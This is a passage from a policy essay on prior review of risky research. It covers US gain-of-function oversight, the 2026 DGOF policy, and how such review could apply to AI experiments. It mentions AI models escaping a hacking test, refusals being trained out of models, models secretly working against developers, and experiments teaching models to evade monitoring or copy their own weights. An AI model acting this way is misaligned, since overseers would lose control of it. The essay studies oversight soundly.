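Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause this kind of work voluntarily. The pause, announced in early 2012, was meant to last 60 days but lasted more than eight months. The dispute returned in 2014 after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. The Cambridge Working Group, whose members included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, asked for limits on experiments that create new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly weighed the risks and benefits.

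In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. PBS Wisconsin reported that the pause covered the H5N1 work in Madison and was partly a response to the group's concerns. The pause lasted until December 2017, while the NSABB and others worked out what should replace it.

In 2016, an ad hoc committee of NIH scientists had to decide whether a pause on risky research covered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and it let the work go ahead. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* draws on released government emails and argues that members raised concerns among themselves but relied on assumptions instead of checking further. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group critical of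 NIH. Even on a more generous reading, a few officials were deciding informally whether risky work would get a formal review.

### P3CO and the projects that never arrived

HHS adopted the P3CO framework in December 2017 to move the decision to the start of a project. The framework applied to work that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. An NIH institute that wanted to fund such a project had to refer the proposal to HHS, where experts from several fields reviewed it as a group and advised on funding.

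HHS reviewed only three projects in the framework's first five years. They included Kawaoka's and Fouchier's continuing bird-flu research, which it approved.

Three could be the right number if such experiments are extremely rare, but GAO found in 2023 that the funding institutes might fail to refer research that needed review, because HHS had given them no standard for deciding what "reasonably anticipated" meant. GAO also wanted HHS to tell Congress and the public more about the review, including the reviewers' expertise. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-376* reprints the framework and GAO's report.

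The NSABB thought the definition was too narrow. It covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, so an experiment could escape review if its product might be only moderately transmissible or moderately virulent but still very dangerous. The framework also excluded all work on vaccines and disease surveillance, whatever its risks, and the board recommended ending those exclusions. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* adds that the board was rather vague about the benefits of making more dangerous viruses and mostly described what might become possible.

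Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH policy official, defended the overall system in testimony to the Senate (Wolinetz 2024). She conceded that it was imperfect and that each policy was a reaction to the most obvious threat at the time, but thought it was arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world. Both judgments could be correct, since a country could lead the world in oversight and still refer very few projects.

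HHS review was limited mainly by its reliance on referrals. However good the reviewers were, they saw only the projects that a funding institute sent them, and the institute had usually already decided that it liked the science. An AI laboratory would probably have the same problem if it let each research team decide whether its own experiment was hazardous enough to send to the committee.

The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect in May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* noted in March 2025 that P3CO and the other older policies would stay in force until a decision on the new one.

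### The suspensions of 2025

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research and required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. NIH had to find the affected projects among its existing grants and suspended about 40, roughly half of them on tuberculosis.

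The order covered some tuberculosis research because its definition listed seven outcomes for any biological agent, including resistance to useful drugs. Tuberculosis researchers often grow bacteria that can survive a new antibiotic, because the mutations show how the drug works and how quickly patients' infections might stop responding to it. Such an experiment fits the definition even if the resistant bacteria are no more contagious than before. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it was already widespread, and the arguments since 2011 had been about creating viruses that could cause new pandemics.

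The definition also required that the work be capable of causing serious harm to society. That requirement could have excluded many routine experiments, but applying it takes a judgment about each one, and in 2025 the government imposed the suspension before it had a review body ready to make those judgments.

The 2025 order broadened the definition of worrying experiments, and it is the clearest example of review covering too much. People on both sides of the older dispute had reason to dislike it. Lipsitch and the Cambridge Working Group had focused on potential pandemic pathogens, a far smaller category. Gronvall and her colleagues, who were less hostile to gain-of-function work, had argued in 2021 that better safety needed a more precise definition.

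The replacement policy was also late. The order's 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025, but the policy is dated July 20, 2026. Some suspended projects were still on hold when it appeared.

### The procedure in the 2026 policy

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces P3CO, the unused 2024 policy and the earlier rules on dual-use research of concern. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. It allows "potential DGOF" research, meaning work that could produce one of the seven outcomes and serious harm, only after a review establishes that the project will not become DGOF research. Purely computational work is mostly exempt.

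A project would go through the following steps:

1. Before applying for money, the lead researcher decides whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
2. If the work might qualify, the researcher and the institutional review entity (IRE), a local expert committee, write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits and submit it with the proposal.
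3. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for projects that researchers missed. If it is considering a potential DGOF project for funding, it asks the researcher and the IRE for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan has to include any changes to the experiment that are needed to keep it out of the prohibited category.
4. The agency passes these documents to the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single federal panel. The ITPRB should make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving them, "to the extent practicable". In a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security, agency heads can request a review within 30 days.
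5. The agency decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the plan becomes a condition of the money, and the IRE checks at least once a year that the researcher is following it.

Researchers must keep reassessing their work after it starts. If they find that an experiment may be dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify the institutional review entity, the responsible official and the funding agency within 24 hours.

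A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. These penalties apply both to deliberately false attestations and to failures to recognize and report DGOF research that nobody had anticipated. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* notes that institutions also risk liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain federal money through false statements. Grant agreements must now state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which would make such a suit easier.

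Much of this addresses the complaints about P3CO. Funding staff no longer make the first decision alone, and the ITPRB can audit up to a quarter of negative attestations each year, so a wrong "no" might be discovered. The policy also sets a threshold for "potential". Relevant experts must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is clearer than the earlier phrase, "reasonably anticipated", although two virologists could easily disagree about what counts as trivial.

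The incentives may now encourage too much caution. Researchers and institutions will probably declare a lot of harmless work, because declaring a harmless project delays it by some months, while failing to declare a project risks five years without funding. One federal panel will then have to sort through whatever the agencies want to fund. Its 90-day limit starts only when it has the documents, so the limit does not cover the time the IRE and the agency take beforehand.

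### A review body that is overdue

The policy gave federal agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to establish the ITPRB and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to research institutions. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their IREs and begin training researchers.

The government does not appear to have announced either the ITPRB or the guidance by early December 2026. A summary of the policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated November 17, mentions neither. An agency could have met a deadline without announcing it, but institutions would still need to see the guidance to follow it.

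The delay matters because the 2025 suspension continues until both exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, confirms that flagged projects stay paused until the agency has its own requirements. Some scientists have therefore been waiting well over a year for a panel that may clear their projects quickly once it meets. The policy has no penalty for an agency that misses its deadline, and no rule that lets projects resume if that happens.

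Prior review of AI experiments would also need someone to decide in advance whether work must wait when a committee does not exist yet or cannot meet its deadline. In biology, waiting is sensible for an experiment that could start a pandemic, but much harder to defend for a drug-resistance study that fell under a broad definition by accident.

### Support and criticism

The administration argues that some experiments are so dangerous that no likely benefit could justify them, and that taxpayers should not pay for them anywhere in the world. It also says the policy allows for essential medical products, including countermeasures against biological weapons. HHS praised the new rules when they came out.

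In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of risky flu research, also welcomed a prohibition that would cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He approved of the case-by-case review for borderline projects as well, because no list can anticipate everything biologists will try. That is a good argument against the older policies, which tied much of their oversight to named pathogens.

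ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the categories were so broad that stopping work in them would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. ASM represents the scientists whose grants are at stake, but the earlier tuberculosis suspensions support its concern, because they showed that a definition of this kind can stop work on an existing disease.

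Other critics think the government has left too much power with the people who do and fund the research. The molecular biologist Alina Chan argued in an August 2026 New York Times essay for an independent regulator with authority over any research that could cause a pandemic. The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research* quotes her case, which rests partly on the fact that much of the current oversight does not cover privately funded research or foreign laboratories. The ITPRB would not satisfy her, because the funding agencies set it up and can decline its advice.

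The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act*, a bill from Senator Rand Paul, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board and require its approval before federal agencies could fund high-risk life-science research. The House text, from the Office of Rep. Morgan Griffith, lists the kinds of research covered and would let the board add others by majority vote. This would remove the conflict that troubled Imperiale in 2012, since the agency paying for an experiment would no longer make the final decision about it. The board would still have no authority over companies that fund their own research.

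## Advance review already tried on AI research

A few institutions have already reviewed AI research, though mostly for milder risks than weapons or deceptive models. Stanford University made some grants conditional on an ethics review, a large AI conference asked authors to describe the harm their papers might do, and AI companies set up internal bodies to assess their models. These efforts differ mainly in when reviewers see the work and what they can withhold from researchers.

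### Stanford's condition on grants

Institutional review boards (IRBs) at US universities protect people who take part in research. Most AI projects never reach an IRB because they study an algorithm, not people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how they tried to fill this gap at Stanford with an Ethics and Society Review. Its panel considers a project's risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world. A large AI institute at the university agreed to withhold grants until applicants had completed the review.

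A proposal went through these steps:

1. The researchers submitted a statement with their grant application, often about a page long. They described the main risks, set out principles that people in their field should follow to reduce them, and explained how their own design applied those principles.
2. The institute judged the applications on merit as usual, then sent the ones it wanted to fund to the review panel.
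3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The panel included philosophers, historians, sociologists and medical researchers as well as computer scientists. Each reader wrote comments and rated their level of concern from 1 to 5, but the researchers saw only the comments.
4. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. It cleared some projects at once and asked the other applicants to respond.
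5. Those applicants discussed the problems with the panel's chairs, by email or in a meeting, until the panel accepted their plans.
6. The panel sent its recommendation to the institute, which kept the final decision about the money.

Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the panel soon had to change the statement to require them to explain what they would do about the risk.

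In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. On the small grants, panel members most often raised harm to particular groups (11 proposals), followed by dual use and failure to involve a diverse range of people in the design (eight each). For 26 of the 35 small proposals, they raised a problem the applicants had not mentioned.

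The panel considered dual use in one small project, whose applicants wanted to build models that interpret remote-sensing data for sustainability work. The applicants acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use such models for mass surveillance, but argued that those governments could already collect the data to train their own. Panel members replied that this assumed malicious users would prefer other datasets, and suggested studying existing surveillance in each area. The panel passed the project without asking for a response. People who run hazardous AI experiments will often make the same argument, that others could do the harm anyway, and a committee would need to test it much more rigorously than this panel did.

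### What the survey can show

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects answered. Of these respondents, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, including 67% of those the panel had asked to respond. All of them would submit a project again, but 37% of those who had passed without a second round would do so only if the institute required it.

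The interviews show more clearly what "influenced" meant. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change, and two described significant ones. One engineer was considering rebuilding a project on smart buildings around privacy. Another researcher could not act on the panel's advice about data collection because they had already collected the data. A medical researcher complained that the panel named concerns without helping to judge how serious they were or whether the benefits outweighed them.

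These answers are encouraging evidence that researchers will tolerate review, but much weaker evidence that review reduces harm. Bernstein and colleagues point out that they did not know how the researchers had thought about ethics beforehand, and that some researchers had applied partly because of the review. Researchers from twelve projects did not answer, and they may have liked the review less. The study also did not compare these projects with similar ones that skipped the review, so it cannot establish whether the changes made anyone safer.

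The trial also provides little evidence about refusal, since the panel did not turn anything down. When the worry is unrepresentative data or lost jobs, a panel can usually find a change that lets the project continue. There may be no such change for an experiment whose purpose is to make a model better at helping with weapons. The designers of Stanford's review treated rejection as a last resort. They wanted panel members to coach applicants, which suits the first kind of project much better than a weapons experiment, although the members were more inclined to act as reviewers.

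### Statements that arrive with the finished paper

The NeurIPS conference, one of the world's largest on AI, tried a lighter requirement in 2020, asking authors to include in every submitted paper a statement of the work's possible good and bad effects on society. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) noted that funders and IRBs can intervene near the start of a project, whereas authors who submit a conference paper have already finished the research.

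NeurIPS reviewers could flag any paper that raised ethical concerns, though the conference did not reject papers solely because of a weak statement. In 2020 the organizers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statement or removed problematic data. Rejected authors lose a publication and may be more careful next time, but, as with the bird-flu papers, rejection comes too late to stop the experiment.

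A computer networking conference faced this problem in 2015. To measure internet censorship, researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to check which websites were reachable. After a long debate, the program committee published the paper with a note at the top about the committee's ethical concerns. By then, the users had already been exposed to any risk from the study.

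Asking researchers about risks earlier may not produce better answers. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research funder required nanoscience applicants to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they felt they lacked the expertise. Those who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. An AI team that fills in a similar form on its own would probably also concentrate on the risks it knows best.

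### Harm outside a board's remit

Researchers cannot begin collecting data from participants without an IRB's approval, but federal rules limit the harms an IRB can weigh. As Bernstein and colleagues note, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A team that trains a model to hack may have no human participants, which would leave the board with nothing to review.

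A dispute at the University of Minnesota shows what this limit can lead to. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two computer scientists there, tested whether someone could insert security flaws into open-source software, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. They used invented identities to send small changes to the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Each change appeared to fix a bug but would have helped create a vulnerability. They called these changes "hypocrite commits" and said they warned the maintainers before anyone added the flawed code to Linux.

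The university's IRB decided that this was not human-subjects research and gave the researchers a letter of exemption. They had not applied at the start because they thought they were studying a process rather than people, so the board apparently ruled only after they had sent the changes. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, banned contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. The researchers withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

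The board arguably misapplied its own rules, since the researchers had deceived the maintainers and taken up their time. But even a stricter board would have focused on the maintainers. If the maintainers had accepted a flawed change, it would have endangered Linux users, who were not participants by any definition. Hazardous AI experiments also mostly threaten people outside the study.

Some institutions have given reviewers a wider remit. Since 2013, Microsoft Research has had an ethics review program that also considers effects on communities and societies. In Germany, the main research funder (the DFG) and the national science academy (the Leopoldina) recommended in 2014 that universities and institutes set up local committees for the ethics of security-relevant research. These committees can consider work from any discipline, including computer science, if somebody could directly misuse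 the results to cause serious harm, so a model trained to hack would qualify. However, the committees mainly advise, and the researcher generally remains responsible for the decision.

### What OpenAI's safety bodies decide

AI companies pay for most of their own experiments, so a condition on university grants does not apply to them. OpenAI's main internal rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concern severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. For each, it defines a "High" threshold, at which a model would significantly increase an existing danger, and a "Critical" threshold, at which a model would create a new kind of danger.

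The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. Before a deployment that the framework covers, staff test the model and report to the group. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and can also make decisions without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

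The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors oversees these decisions and can reverse them, which makes it a stronger check than the advisory group, at least on paper. But it reviews decisions that management has already made, so an experiment may be over by the time the committee looks at it.

Both bodies deal mainly with deployment, which includes releasing a new frontier model, publishing a model's weights, and using a significantly more capable agent inside the company. OpenAI can apply the framework earlier if it expects a model to pose a severe risk during development, and a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards from development onward. The framework has no general requirement that the advisory group approve research experiments before they start.

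The framework calls for some of the experiments that a prior review would examine. Testers are supposed to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and to fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights. OpenAI treats these experiments as measurement. According to a footnote, a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. Dangerous-capability fine-tuning is an attempt to cause such an increase, so the exception should apply. But researchers would not know whether the attempt had succeeded until they had trained the model.

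OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules, has a similar focus. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and some internal uses in which a model might get around human oversight. It refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who governs deployment.

Other leading developers also built their published rules around a model's abilities. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards for a more dangerous model were adequate. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required an internal body to approve a written safety case before such a model was released. These documents set out checks on models that have become dangerous, not on plans to make models dangerous. Either company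 may also review hazardous experiments under rules it has not published.

### Who reviewed the gpt-oss experiment

Outside experts advised OpenAI on its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss in 2025 before the experiment was complete. Most AI experiments do not get outside advice that early.

OpenAI had already tried the method on o4-mini, one of its closed models. It then sent a draft paper, details of the training data and transcripts from the altered o4-mini to outside reviewers at METR and SecureBio and to the computer scientist Daniel Kang. After receiving their comments, OpenAI ran the experiment on the larger of the two gpt-oss models (METR, 2025). The review therefore took place before the main experiment but after a very similar one on o4-mini.

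OpenAI also kept the reviewers' task narrow. It accepted suggestions for drawing out more of the model's dangerous ability and running more tests if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and staff could carry them out within 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited suggestions for reducing the risk. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

Some of the advice was the opposite of what a biosafety committee would give. Models still did worse than human experts on a biology test that involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and METR recommended training the model on material more like this test. In response, OpenAI took procedures from the internet, had its o3 model insert errors, and trained gpt-oss to find them. This was good advice for measuring the worst case, since a determined criminal might do the same. But the outside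 reviewers were also helping to make the hazardous model more capable, while their instructions gave them no role in deciding whether it was safe to build.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. OpenAI published its reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations. One was to drop the error-finding test from the criteria for dangerous biology because it was an imperfect measure. OpenAI kept the test because it provided a safety signal that the other tests did not. A formal committee could usefully copy this practice of publishing rejected advice with the reasons.

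METR was less satisfied with the threshold. It had asked for clear criteria for rating a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. METR could therefore judge how thoroughly OpenAI had tested the model, but could not check whether the scores justified the conclusion. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

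The Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the testing and concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached the High threshold in biology or hacking. The scores seem to support this. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest, and no model could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints. Wallace and colleagues left the final judgment about the risk of release to the company's wider process.

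These reviews covered the experiment's method and then its result. OpenAI staff may also have needed permission to begin, but neither METR's account nor the model card's description of the testing mentions any. A named body's review of the release is documented, but for the fine-tuning that came before it, these sources mention only advice on how to do it better.

A committee would probably have approved the gpt-oss experiment quickly, because OpenAI kept the altered weights to itself and had already seen what the method did to o4-mini. But the experiment was meant to test whether the model could cross the High threshold. If it had, OpenAI would have had a dangerous model that did not refuse requests, and the advisory group would not yet have considered the matter. OpenAI had already created something close to this at least once, when it trained the refusals out of a version of ChatGPT agent,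 a system it was treating as High in biology. Neither the model card nor the paper presents that step as unusual, and such routine steps may be the hardest for any committee to catch.

### Controls on research since mid-2026

OpenAI began paying more attention to the research stage after its models escaped from a hacking test in July 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload and decided whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under tighter isolation, and others needed changes first.

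This comes close to prior review of individual experiments. The main criterion was containment, as it is for most local biosafety committees. OpenAI did not say who made the decisions. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which is a useful precedent because critics often fear that review would delay safety research the most.

In August, OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Under the 2025 framework, the company should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Many other Astra workloads stayed paused, but some training and testing continued under the new controls. The company may have been right that these controls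 were sufficient, but it was applying its own rule to its own model and had a competitive reason to continue.

OpenAI plans to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, already sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The safeguard for research is to contain models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments.

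Any internal review also depends on the employees who test the models and prepare the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relates a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. Whichever account is right, a company can reorganize its own reviewers whenever it likes, but not an outside committee.

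OpenAI has since agreed to give more outsiders access to its research, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as unfinished models, source code and training data. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training.

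This should give outsiders a much earlier view than the gpt-oss reviewers had, and OpenAI says public reports will follow. But the assessors will be studying models and training runs the company has already decided on. They may also see less than they expected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot program much more restrictive.

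## Which AI experiments would have to be submitted

A review committee can judge only the projects that meet its trigger, the rule that decides which projects need review. The trigger largely explains why HHS saw three projects in five years under P3CO, and why the 2025 suspensions stopped tuberculosis work that few people had worried about. Biologists have tried three kinds of trigger, based on lists of dangerous agents, worrying experiments and worrying outcomes, and each has a rough equivalent in AI.

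### Agents, experiments and outcomes

A list of biological agents is the easiest trigger to apply, because anyone can check it in a minute and two people will nearly always get the same answer. The 2014 dual-use policy covered 15 named microbes and toxins, and a project needed review only if it used one of them and could produce one of seven listed effects. The 2024 policy, scheduled to take effect in May 2025, extended the list to all 68 agents that the government then regulated as select agents, plus some others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

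An agent list misses whatever its drafters did not think of. The Congressional Research Service cites critics who say it "assumes that we already know what to worry about". According to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity advisers endorse tighter pathogen research reviews and recommendations*, the NSABB found that the dual-use framework covered only a small fraction of life-science research. *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* (Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues, 2023) identifies a more basic problem, which is that the list describes the organism a researcher starts with, while the danger to the public depends on the organism she ends up with. A scientist who makes an obscure, unlisted virus spread easily between people could avoid review.

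The Fink report of 2004, formally the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, listed types of experiment instead. The 2026 policy lists outcomes that can make research dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. In short form, the two lists look very similar:

| Seven experiments in the Fink report | Seven outcomes in the DGOF definition |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or a vaccine's effect |
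| Make a microbe resist useful drugs | Make an agent resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection |
| Help a microbe evade detection | (part of the outcome above) |
| Make a microbe more virulent, or a harmless one virulent | Make an agent more harmful |
| Make a pathogen more transmissible | Make an agent more stable, transmissible or easy to spread |
| Change which hosts a pathogen infects | Change which hosts or tissues an agent infects |
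| Turn an agent or toxin into a weapon | (no direct equivalent) |
| (no direct equivalent) | Make a host population more susceptible |
| (synthesizing smallpox was an example of weaponization) | Recreate an eradicated or extinct agent |

Wain-Hobson also points out that most of the 2026 categories were already in the Fink report. They overlap because Fink's panel, which worked under the National Research Council, described most of its experiments by what they would achieve. The larger differences are in how the categories were to be applied and what they covered. The panel wanted experts to discuss these experiments case by case, and warned that nobody could separate legitimate from prohibited research in advance or in categorical terms. Its categories did not specify how much harm had to be possible. They covered only microbes and their products at first, and the panel expected later versions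 to go further.

The DGOF definition applies to research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome, if serious harm to society could follow. It covers unlisted organisms and side effects that a researcher can foresee but does not want, but it misses effects the researcher does not foresee. In one case that Fink's panel discussed, Australian scientists added an immune-system gene to mousepox while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice. They would have told a reviewer beforehand that they expected infertile mice, but the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice.

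### How likely is "non-trivial"?

Any review requirement based on an experiment's outcomes requires a forecast of those outcomes. Under the 2026 policy, the test for potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research is whether experts would expect a listed outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood" or consider it highly unlikely.

The policy gives no numerical threshold for likelihood. Suppose an experiment has a 3% chance of making a virus more transmissible. One reviewer might call that highly unlikely, while another might think it far too high for a flu virus. The second reviewer is taking the severity of a flu pandemic into account, although the policy makes likelihood and consequences separate tests.

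The government had already suggested almost the same wording in 2023, as a definition of "reasonably anticipated". Inglesby and colleagues accepted it as reasonable for the time being and asked for more work on it. The Institute for Progress' *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023) asked for numerical thresholds where possible. It cited the federal definition of virulent Newcastle disease virus, which infects poultry. A strain qualifies if it scores at least 0.7 on a standard test in day-old chicks, or if it has a particular protein sequence. The institute also proposed a team of forecasters at NIH to estimate how likely an experiment was to meet such a threshold.

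The final policy has neither, and RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still recommends that agencies adopt objective, defined criteria. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said in Reardon's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

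AI researchers can test a model before and after training far more quickly and cheaply than a virologist can test a virus in ferrets. An AI rule could therefore set a threshold like the one for Newcastle disease, such as a score on a hacking test that no publicly available model has reached. Predicting whether an experiment will cross the threshold may be harder. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, for example, had expected the model they trained only to write insecure code.

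A trial run on a weaker model would help, as OpenAI's run on o4-mini did before the company fine-tuned gpt-oss. The committee could accept the trial as evidence of the likely outcome, though a stronger model might still gain abilities that the weaker one did not.

### The exemption for computational work

The 2026 policy does not restrict purely computational research, even if it produces software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. A virologist can therefore design a more transmissible virus on her computer without review, but needs review before building it in the laboratory.

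The exemption excludes most of the AI experiments that a committee might want to review. For example, a team could use federal money to fine-tune a language model on virology and test how much it would help a weapon-maker, without asking the ITPRB. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reported that an interagency group would follow developments in AI and biology, which is different from approving experiments.

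In 2023, Inglesby and colleagues made a reasonable case that it was premature to include computational work, although they favored stricter review of pathogen research. They thought it would be hard to know in advance whether someone would misuse a model built for a benign purpose, and biosafety committees had little experience with such work. They also worried that bad rules would discourage researchers from using computer models as a safer alternative to altering live viruses. But they recognized that some computational results create information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. They noted that many people expected near-future AI models to pose a risk of catastrophe, and urged the government to set a target for making recommendations on oversight.

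The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBIO)* now asks Congress to extend dual-use oversight to computational research and to the private sector. The center considers the present risks low but expects them to grow as AI improves. It wants a narrow law aimed at models that could lead to a pathogen capable of killing huge numbers of people worldwide. It also wants standards for testing such models and a process for deciding which biological datasets should be restricted to approved users.

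Data could also trigger review. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes oversight of newly created datasets, but not existing ones. One practical advantage is that a reviewer can see that a team plans to measure which mutations make a virus more dangerous long before anyone knows what a model will learn from the results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* proposes a broader assessment before AI-enabled biological research begins, covering the model's capabilities, the intended use and any safer alternatives.

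All these proposals concern biology. Even if Congress adopted them all, a laboratory could still train a model to hack or to deceive its operators without submitting anything for review.

### Dual-use rules for language models

Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis go further in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They argue that the framework for dual-use research of concern (DURC) should apply to language models in general, and they rewrite the NSABB's seven categories to fit them. "Disrupts immunity" becomes the failure of watermarks and fact-checking tools to keep up with AI-written text. A change in "host range" becomes the falling cost of models, which widens the range of people who can misuse them. A more susceptible population becomes a society that relies heavily on what chatbots write.

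They conclude that research on language models can count as dual use research of concern (DURC), but they do not want to prohibit it. They see much of the DURC framework's value as political, because it would make governments acknowledge how much these models matter. Their recommendations include testing models for intentional abuse, checking training data, watermarking output and dividing responsibility among developers and users.

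The rewritten categories work better as an argument for paying attention to language models than as a trigger for review. They mostly describe language models as a technology, so they would apply equally to a team improving translation into Welsh and a team training a model on nerve agents. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that biology's guidelines were hard to use because they told scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen kinds of damage. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* has a similar problem. It suggests compulsory approval for "high-risk AI research (like AGI-aligned projects)", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. That phrase is unclear enough that a safety team and a product team could each conclude that it covered the other team's work and not their own.

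A closer translation would describe what researchers do to a particular model. The equivalent of drug resistance might be training a model so that later safety training cannot remove a bad behavior. Evading detection would mean training a model to hide its actions from monitoring software, and transmissibility might mean teaching a model to copy its own weights to other computers. Researchers could tell fairly easily whether they were planning any of these.

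### Three triggers and three experiments

The triggers from biology suggest three rules for AI:

- **Model:** Researchers submit any experiment that changes a model above a set level of ability, or one whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. This corresponds to the list of agents.
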